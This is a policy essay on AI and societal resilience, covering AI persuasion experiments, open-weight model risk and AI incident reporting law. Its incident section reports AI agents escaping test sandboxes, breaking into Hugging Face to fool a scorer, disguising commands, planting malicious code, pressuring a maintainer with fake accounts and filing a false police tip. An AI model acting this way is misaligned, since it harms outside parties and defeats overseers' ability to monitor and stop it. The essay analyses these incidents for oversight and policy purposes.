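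Some election measures are easy to test, and one popular idea, labelling AI-generated political messages, has already done badly. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages moved their views by almost 10 percentage points. The labels made no difference to this effect, although most participants believed them.

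### How well AI persuades

Labels matter more if AI is better at persuasion than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI model or a person who tried to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

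Compared with the control group, AI moved opinion by about 13 points, elite debaters by 8.3 and ordinary people by 4.7. The debaters, four of them world champions, did worse than AI even though they had helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and were competing for a £1,000 prize. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, while professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 7 pence.

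AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much information it can deliver. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the human debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants were bad at noticing their partner's factual errors.

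When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect.

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to a conversation and been paid for it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) examined what happens when a chatbot has to wait for an opportunity to persuade. They built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups.

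For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also expressed these effects as vote shifts by treating answers about a payment of $1,500 a month as votes for or against it. Covert argument shifted 1 percent of the vote, and the open conversation shifted 21 percent. The plausible range for the covert shift was −1.6 to 3.7 points, so it may have been zero.

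One reason is that the topic rarely came up. The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered the topic, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested questions to the app after seeing how few openings there were. But even users who did receive an argument moved by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a long discussion. The covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did, and was less willing to keep using it.

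A determined company might persuade people more effectively. Velez and colleagues kept the hidden instructions mild and did not train the model to be more persuasive, and their participants knew they were in a study. On the other hand, they chose a topic on which few people have firm views, and they paid people to use the chatbot often. If most voters used the same chatbot, even a real shift of 1 percent of the vote from one candidate to another would change the gap between them by 2 points, enough to decide a close election.

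The two studies fit the normal-technology view that a capability does not determine its effects. AI can already persuade better than a champion debater, but this requires a long conversation about politics, and few people seek one out. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis from late September, weeks before the midterm elections, in which about 0.5 percent of Americans' conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting.

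This suggests that election officials should worry more about campaigns and fraudsters who start such conversations themselves, for example by text message, than about a slight hidden bias in a general assistant. A speed limit on campaign chatbots would help only a little, because AI still moved opinion by nearly 10 points at human speed and a campaign could run thousands of copies at once. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors regularly ask popular chatbots the same questions and check whether the answers become more political. Such audits would be cheap and could catch a company that changed its chatbot's instructions, but they would miss private messages from a campaign.

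### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion

The largest sum linked to AI resilience is a $25 billion commitment from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, describes it as a commitment to societal resilience. On its website, however, the foundation divides the money between a programme for AI resilience and one for life sciences and curing diseases, without giving the share of each.

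The foundation also gave no time frame when it made the commitment in October 2025, as Fortune (2026) noted. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba promises the money only "in the years ahead". Zaremba co-founded OpenAI and runs the resilience programme, which starts with biological defences, cybersecurity for organisations with little money, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people.

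Spending has been much smaller so far, though it is growing quickly. At the end of 2025 the foundation held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares, and it had given away about $41 million that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. By December it had approved $1 billion in grants within eight months and paid out hundreds of millions, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

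Even if all of that counted towards the $25 billion, it would be only 4 percent. Some of it probably doesn't count, because Taylor's figure also covers work on jobs and community programmes. For resilience alone, Zaremba mentions a little over $130 million in grants that the foundation was finalising. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) report in *Public Data for Health* that the life sciences programme has announced $100 million for its first grants, on Alzheimer's disease, and over $125 million for health data.

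Still, $130 million is 13 times what Congress gives CAISI in a year, so one private foundation can strongly influence which kinds of resilience get built. Its wealth also depends on OpenAI's success. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2026) reports that leaders of other non-profits worry about the foundation's independence and accountability. The foundation has no obvious reason to avoid paying for a hospital's cybersecurity, but it might hesitate to fund research that could lead to stricter rules for OpenAI. Governments would be unwise to rely on it for independent testing of AI models, which Zaremba wants to support.

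### Whether resilience is too broad an idea

Woollaston gathered views from more than 50 experts, who disagreed about what AI resilience means. People who restore lost data use the term to mean recovering after an AI agent deletes something, while governance staff use it to mean evidence they can show a regulator. The Atlantic Council applies the term to climate change, pandemics and ordinary people's mindsets. A $50 million partnership between the Rockefeller Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation will help cities use AI in public services, which is closer to adoption. If resilience covers all of this, a government can apply the label to almost any policy, and nobody can show that the policy has failed.

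The objection is fair to the way many people use the word, but a narrower meaning is available. Let Q(t) be the share of normal service that people still receive t hours after something goes wrong, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. If N people depend on the service and it takes T hours to recover fully, the total loss is

Loss = N × ∫₀ᵀ (1 − Q(t)) dt

In the water example, 36 hours without water for 100,000 people is a loss of 3.6 million person-hours. With manual controls, the loss falls to 400,000 person-hours if staff have never practised using them, and to zero if they have. A policy adds resilience, in this narrow sense, if it reduces the loss from a particular failure, as backup generators would. Safer AI models and DNA screening would count as prevention, which can be just as valuable but needs a different test.

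PCAST, a council that advises the US president on science and technology, has similarly proposed that the government set "minimum viable delivery objectives" for essential services, meaning the least that each service must provide when things go wrong. For instance, a water company might have to supply drinking water to every household within 24 hours of losing its control system, and a regulator could check whether it was able to.

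The difficulty with public institutions is agreeing on what counts as normal service. For example, there is no accepted figure for how much local news a town needs. Some useful measures are still possible, and the ones in this table would cost fairly little to collect.

| Service | Failure to test or observe | Figure to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Water supply | Staff lose the AI control system | Person-hours without water |
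| Hospitals | Staff lose access to electronic records | Hours until they can safely treat emergency patients |
| Elections | Testers secretly give a trial chatbot a political bias | Days until outside auditors notice |
| Jobs | A large employer replaces workers with AI | Weeks until benefits arrive, and share in similar work a year later |
| Local press | A newspaper closes or cuts staff | Months until another reporter covers the town council |

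Regulators could test water companies, hospitals and chatbot auditors with drills, and should choose the dates themselves so that nobody can prepare just for the drill. Policies on jobs and local news are harder to test, because many things besides AI affect both. To learn whether such a policy worked, researchers would have to compare places that had it with similar places that did not.

The drills should begin before AI takes over much more of the work, so that there is a baseline for later results. If a water company's staff need two hours to restart the pumps by hand this year and six hours in three years, the regulator will know that the company is losing the skills it would need in an emergency.

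## Open models

A water company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep using it if the supplier goes bankrupt or a government restricts newer versions. Open models are in the resilience agenda because of such benefits, but they are also its most disputed part. Narayanan and Kapoor support open models only if AI remains a normal technology.

### Three ways open models could reduce risk

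One argument for open models is that they add variety, so a flaw in any one model affects fewer products. This works only if the models differ. Most users may download the same leading model, and a model trained on another model's answers may share its weaknesses. Fixes also spread more slowly with open models, because each user has to replace their downloaded copy, while a company can fix a closed model for every customer at once.

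Open models also let defenders work without a company's permission. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), when its staff used AI to analyse the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, they first sent the attacker's commands to leading closed models. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines. They analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and the passwords and keys in those records never left the company.

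Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but its staff wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on closed ones. Advance approval might have prevented the problem, and Hugging Face has since joined OpenAI's trusted-access programme for defenders, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. But approval would not have kept the stolen data on Hugging Face's own systems. The company advises other organisations to choose and check a model they can run themselves before an incident. Few hospitals could run the strongest open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each.

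Open models also help researchers. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if only a few companies can build advanced models, only their staff will have the deep access that safety research needs. Anyone with a model's parameters can study its inner workings and repeat an experiment on the same model years later. But researchers can learn little from the parameters about how the developer made the model, and Fist and colleagues point out that developers of both open and closed models disclose very little about this.

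The remaining argument is that open models limit developers' power. In Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), 25 companies and groups argue that open models create competition between developers and also in chips, cloud services and applications. A business can adapt an open model, keep its own data and avoid depending on one supplier, which makes it harder for any developer to dictate prices or terms.

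However, open models spread control over the use of AI more than control over its development. Training a leading model is still very expensive, and a company that publishes one model can keep the next one closed. It can also attach conditions to the models it publishes, as Moonshot did when it released Kimi K3 under a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Businesses have to respect such conditions, but they don't stop criminals from using the model.

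### The case against release

Even the letter's signatories concede that developers lose control of a model once they release it, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. A company that discovers a danger in its closed model can ban users, add filters or withdraw the model, but it can't do any of this to a copy of an open model on someone else's computer.

Users can also remove an open model's safeguards, for example by training it further until it stops refusing requests, though often they don't need to. When CAISI asked a DeepSeek model to help with hacking and scams, the model never refused, according to an article in Just Security. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that closed models may have an advantage here, because their use might be easier to monitor.

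In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described attackers who used cheap open models as well as closed ones, so its report doesn't show how many of the attacks would have happened without open models.

### The marginal-risk test

Marginal risk is a way to ask that question about a particular model. It is the harm to expect if a developer releases the model minus the harm to expect if it doesn't:

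Marginal risk = H(release) − H(no release)

The second term includes everything people can already do with closed models, search engines, existing software and earlier open models. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds almost no marginal risk if a web search gives the same explanation. Hong and colleagues made a similar comparison in biology by giving half their novices only the internet, but they measured what AI adds to the internet rather than what open models add to closed ones.

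Kimi K3 is a good example because two governments tested it just before Moonshot published its parameters. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two best closed models did so in 6 and 7.

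Suppose 1,000 criminals each attack one company with a network as weak as the simulated one. Fifty have illicit access to a closed model that succeeds 6 times in 10. The other 950 use the best open model they can download, GLM-5.2, which never succeeds. The number of criminals and their access to closed models are invented.

| Newest open model | Its success rate | Total break-ins | Break-ins added by its release |
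|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 0 in 10 | 30 | (starting point) |
| Kimi K3 | 1 in 10 | 125 | 95 |
| A model as good as the closed one | 6 in 10 | 600 | 475 |
| A second model of the same quality | 6 in 10 | 600 | 0 |

Kimi K3 is much worse than the closed model, yet its release quadruples the number of break-ins because it reaches 950 criminals who had nothing as good. If 500 of the criminals already had access to the closed model, Kimi K3 would add only 50 break-ins to the existing 300. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor complain of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers use AI, and they want more funding for research on it.

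The table also leaves out the benefit to defenders. If the release of Kimi K3 helped them secure a fifth of the companies, break-ins would fall from 125 to 100, still 70 more than if the model had not been released. To cancel the added harm, defenders would have to secure 76 percent of the companies after the release of Kimi K3, and 95 percent after the release of a model as good as the closed one. The more capable an open model is, the more important it is that defenders use it quickly, which hospitals and schools have not managed to do so far.

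The last row shows a weakness in the test. Once one strong open model is public, the next adds almost nothing, so every later developer can truthfully call its release harmless. Small steps that each pass the test can also add up to a large increase in attacks. Regulators could correct for this by also comparing each new model with what attackers could do on a fixed date, such as a year earlier.

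Marginal risk is also about people who misuse a model, but a highly capable model might do harm that nobody intended. Constantin reports that in August Kimi K3 escaped a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. That did little damage, but if a far more capable open model did the same, nobody could switch off every copy. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for open models assumes that people remain in control, so it would no longer apply in that case.

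### The open models of late 2026

The strongest open models now match closed ones on some tests and trail far behind on others. On 1 December Amazon (2026) released Ergo and compared it with its rivals, including Large 4 from the Paris company Mistral. The table gives some of the scores, in percent. Amazon ran most of these tests itself.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Mistral Large 4 | Best closed model compared |
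|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (coding) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 59.1 | 75.2 (Fable 5.2) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 63.3 | 46.2 | 30.1 | 65.2 (Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5) |
| AI SWE (Amazon's private software tasks) | 58.6 | 65.4 | 39.4 | 85.3 (Opus 5.5) |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 35.7 | 21.3 | 3.1 | 70.2 (Fable 5.2) |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's private long tasks) | 13.1 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 72.6 (Fable 5.2) |

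Kimi K3.1 Pro beats every closed model in the comparison on DeepSWE, but Fable 5.2 scores more than five times as high as Kimi on Amazon's long tasks. Developers can tune a model for a public test, intentionally or not, while Amazon kept its private tasks out of Ergo's training. Those tasks come from Amazon's own business and may still suit Ergo, which would explain why it beats Kimi on them. The results are more convincing as evidence of how far open models trail closed ones, because Amazon had no reason to exaggerate that gap.

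A general index can hide differences on specific tasks. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but GPT-6 Astra scores almost twice as high on Terminal-Bench Science. AISI's tests are a better guide to hacking ability, and on those Kimi K3.1 Pro is about five months behind.

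### The letter and its critics

The letter supporting open models appeared on 24 July, eight days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that news of a renewed push within the Trump administration to ban Chinese models had broken four days before the letter. The signatories, who include Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Mozilla, asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" and to give startups more access to computing power. They argued that closed models are not safe by default, since they can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

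The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* (2026) called the letter partly self-interested. Nvidia sells chips for running models, and Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face build open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which would gain from a ban on Chinese competitors, were not among the original signatories. OpenAI signed soon afterwards, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*.

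A bigger problem is that the signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That is a reasonable rule for a closed model, which its developer can withdraw after the first serious incident. With an open model, it may be too late to do anything about the model by the time harm is first demonstrated.

### Why it matters that the best open models are Chinese

China's open models limit how long the leader of the AI race can keep its lead in any particular ability, since anyone can download an equivalent a few months later. American restrictions can also push American users towards Chinese products. After the break-in at Hugging Face, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, argued that there was no reason to limit American models "on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*).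 His argument is strong for analysing an attack but weaker for carrying one out, which American models do better.

Racing may also help Chinese competitors. In July the White House's Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5. If he is right, each American advance also improves the next Chinese open model. The letter's signatories defend distillation as a common technique and want narrow rules against unlawful copying. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested sanctions.

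Supporters of openness want to reduce dependence on a few American companies, but the strongest alternative comes from companies that answer to the Chinese government, which could stop future releases. Just Security reports that CAISI has found serious security flaws in Chinese open models and close agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's ideology. An organisation that runs such a model on its own computers can keep its data private, but it still gets the model's flaws and biases.

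Ergo makes the choice somewhat easier. It scores 4 points lower than Kimi K3.1 Pro on DeepSWE and 17 points lower on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but a company that switched to it might get better results on work like Amazon's. Other American open models are further behind, with Reflection's Beam scoring 42 percent on DeepSWE. An American ban on Chinese models would therefore hurt law-abiding users less than it would have in July, but attackers could still download the models.

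### Delay, early access and testing

Developers and governments have options between releasing everything at once and banning open models. One is to remove hacking data from a model's training, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) describes how the company measured the effect on its own test, which gives a model up to three attempts to exploit a recently disclosed software flaw. A version trained with the hacking data solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 81 percent for the released version and 33.3 percent for the older Kimi K3.

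Removing the data therefore undid only a small part of the improvement. It may also have made the model less useful to defenders, which is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor generally dislike removing abilities that have both good and harmful uses. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash solved 85.7 percent, so an attacker could have used that model instead. AISI's results are evidence against this, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open model to match Mythos 5 in its tests.

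Moonshot also follows a principle that an open release should not advance what AI can do in hacking. It says Kimi K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Such a rule gives defenders some time, but it sets no upper limit on what open models can do. If closed models become able to shut down a power grid, the rule would allow an open model to do the same three months later.

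Delayed release has the same limits as other ways of lengthening the buffer. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the parameters by 4 November. Those 12 days are long enough for a software company to repair a few urgent flaws, but anyone could use the model through Moonshot's services in the meantime, so defenders had no head start. Z.ai did better by giving GLM-5.3 to selected security partners first, though only for about two weeks. A delay of three months would help more, provided no rival released a similar model first.

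Testing before release is the most useful of these measures, because the results show whether a delay is worthwhile. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the parameters. But Moonshot's hosting arrangements restricted them to a few tests, and they had to estimate the model's overall hacking ability from a single set of 41 tasks. Testers would learn more if they received the parameters several weeks early, because they could then remove the safeguards and train the model further, as attackers will.

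Kapoor and Narayanan accept voluntary testing in their later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, but for open models there is a good case for also agreeing beforehand what happens after a bad test result. A developer could promise to hold a model back for three months if it completes a simulated attack that no earlier open model could, and to give it to hospitals' software suppliers and other defenders during that time. American agencies could ask Amazon to make this promise, but they have little influence over Moonshot or Z.ai, so it would achieve most if China's government wanted it too.

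## Reporting and investigating AI incidents

Testing a model before release can reveal what it might do, but in the summer of 2026 some tests went wrong, and AI agents acted against outside organisations without permission. Advocates of resilience want companies to report such incidents so that others can avoid repeating them.

### From an event to a lesson

First, somebody has to notice that something went wrong and tell a person or organisation able to act. The recipient triages the report by deciding how urgent it is. Investigators then work out the cause and share their findings with everyone who runs similar systems, and these operators make repairs. If any of these steps fails, the same kind of incident can happen again.

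The aviation industry learned from a crash that airlines need a way to share incident reports. In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on its way to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an air traffic controller's clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

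In 1976 the US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Its analysts remove the names, alert anyone who needs to act and publish many of the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents and has a legal right to the wreckage and recordings.

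AI has few of aviation's arrangements for reporting and investigating incidents. No neutral body collects reports from the whole industry, and no American investigator has an automatic right to a developer's records. Nobody can order every company to fix a dangerous testing practice, the way aviation regulators can ground a type of aircraft. Aviation also has many independent witnesses, whereas the only full record of what an AI agent did often belongs to the company that built it.

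Copying aviation's immunity would need some care, because it protects individual pilots, not airlines. If a company's AI agents break into another business, the victim should be able to claim damages. Kapoor and Narayanan, who see the 2026 incidents mainly as security failures, want companies to be liable for them. Liability may discourage frank reports. In aviation, the law partly addresses this by barring the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in suits for damages, so victims have to prove their case in other ways.

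### What incident databases leave out

Most public knowledge of AI incidents comes from the news. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, relies largely on media reports, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically scans news articles. Both are useful for finding examples of failures, but not for estimating how common each kind is.

Suppose AI systems wrongly refuse benefits to 1,000 people and chatbots insult 20 customers. If journalists cover 1 percent of the refusals and half of the insults, a database built from the news will contain ten cases of each, although the refusals are 50 times as common. If journalists then start covering 2 percent of the refusals, the number recorded will double without any change in the systems.

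Counts based on companies' own disclosures have a different bias, because a company that searches its records and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that never searches. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. But when KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* appeared in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped from tests. Meta has since disclosed incidents too.

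### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face is unusually well documented, because Hugging Face, OpenAI and a group of outside researchers have all published accounts. At the time, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards turned off. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
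|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders of incident response still did not know how significant the board was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert | Staff traced the activity to the hacking test and let it continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
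| 11–13 July | Hugging Face detected intruders | It shut them out and later told law enforcement |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert | Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Stolen passwords and keys matched those in Hugging Face's investigation | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and went public on 21 July |

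The victim noticed the break-in first, with help from its own AI-based monitoring, but did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks before the break-in began. Detection worked on 27 June, and staff identified the right test, but they failed at triage because they did not see that agents working together outside their limits were a reason to stop. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

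OpenAI stopped training and running the main model involved on 25 July. It is now writing rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and who may halt a test, and building software that ends a test if nobody answers an alert. OpenAI estimates, with hindsight, that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but an alert was not enough in June. Hugging Face closed the flaws the agents had used and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes, even at weekends.

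### What outside investigators could and could not examine

OpenAI let three researchers from METR and the non-profit Redwood Research investigate the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their six days of work at OpenAI, for which they took no payment. They received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

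OpenAI's report describes the agents as trying to steal the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible. Hiding the solutions better would help if the agents wanted them, but it would do little to stop agents from trying to fool a scorer. Removing impossible tasks, which OpenAI also names as a cause, would probably help more.

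The investigators also found that agents disguised some of their commands in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. The tampering was small in scale and seemed aimed at the scorer, not at people. Still, crash investigators don't have this problem with a flight recorder.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own response to the incident. It could also redact non-public information, though the investigators reported no important redactions beyond those they described. The San Francisco news site Mission Local notes that the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The public knows about the warnings in May and June largely because OpenAI chose to describe them. Its disclosures were incomplete, since Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May.

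A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the investigation wanted AI companies to give neutral investigators "NTSB-level access", by law if necessary. METR itself wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. This access would have let them test whether training had taught the agents to cheat, which they couldn't determine from transcripts alone.

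### A software project and a police tip line

During a July test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 strayed beyond AISI's simulated network, submitted malicious code to a real software project, and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI disclosed the incident in August and has since changed its procedures. It says no harm resulted. AISI and Anthropic both published investigations in October.

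AISI could replay the incident with one detail changed, which crash investigators can't do. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports replays in which AISI told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. A clearer warning in the instructions would therefore probably not have prevented the incident. Newer Claude models attacked less often but remarked more often that they were being tested, so replays may become a less reliable guide to how models behave outside tests.

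The same month, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune. On 9 October the company disclosed this and other cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. It called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

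Hugging Face's security staff could recognise an attack, but the Philadelphia police had little chance of noticing anything unusual, because a false tip from an AI model looks like any other false tip. In cases like this, only the developer can connect the event to its model, so reporting depends on how carefully the developer searches its own records.

### Who has to report, and how fast

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first American state law to require reports of serious incidents with frontier models. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), reports that New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. The table compares the main rules and one federal proposal.

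| Law or bill | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Deaths or injuries from loss of control or stolen models, catastrophic harm, some deception by models | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Much the same as California | State financial regulator | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
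| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of basic rights | The Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | In force, with fines possible since August |
| FRONTIER Act | Largest frontier developers | Serious safety incidents | Federal government | 72 hours | Bill introduced in July |

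None of the three 2026 cases killed or injured anyone, so they fell outside most of SB 53. An official from California's emergency services office told a hearing in August that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The bill's threshold for catastrophic harm is also high, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the California Assembly's analysis.

The rule on deception comes closest to covering the Hugging Face case. It applies when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, except during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI's test was meant to elicit hacking, not deception, so a lawyer could argue that this exception doesn't apply. But the rule may still not cover the case, because the agents seem to have been trying to fool a scorer rather than OpenAI's staff, and the deception must also show a materially higher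 risk of catastrophe. The legislature probably wasn't thinking of such cases, since the law's opening findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), describe incident reporting as a way to monitor AI's "post-deployment impacts".

The EU's duty is broader on paper, but some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers internal tests, The Next Web reported in October.

A shorter deadline alone would have made no difference in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI went public a day after it made the connection. If developers also had to report near misses, a 72-hour deadline would have given the state a report on the alert of 27 June by 30 June, 11 days before the break-in, and a report on the compromise of 5 July by 8 July. Under California's 15-day deadline, the same reports would have been due on 12 July, during the attack, and on 20 July, after it. The state would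 still have needed someone able to understand an early report and persuade OpenAI to stop the test.

Requiring reports of near misses would greatly increase the number of reports. No emergency office could review anything close to the millions of transcripts that Anthropic's own search flagged. Singer and colleagues treat triage as one of the choices California still has to make. The state could sensibly require a short, fast report when an agent reaches an outside system or takes control of an internal one, and a quarterly summary of everything less serious.

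California may now broaden SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI wants a stronger version of the law. In September Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies to recommend by 16 November how to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the reporting duty, according to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the hack would have been covered by his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

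Congress has moved more slowly. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as a way to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules. Another House bill would require frontier developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Such reports could provide a warning before an incident occurs. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the floor. If these bills do not pass by early January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

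Other developers may learn nothing from an incident report even if it reaches the right office. CalMatters (2025) explained that under SB 53 the public cannot obtain these reports through records requests, and that the versions lawmakers and the governor receive may be redacted. The emergency services office must publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027. Anonymous reporting works in aviation because thousands of pilots could have written any given report. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a summary has to be vague to hide who reported, which makes it of little use to engineers.

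Companies also have legal reasons to stay vague about AI incidents. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, arguing that its lack of safeguards led to a hack by its AI agent, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The suit may make other companies more careful with their agents, but their lawyers may also advise them to publish less than OpenAI did.

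### Protecting employees who speak up

If a company misjudges or hides a warning, its employees may be the only people able to tell anyone. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed.

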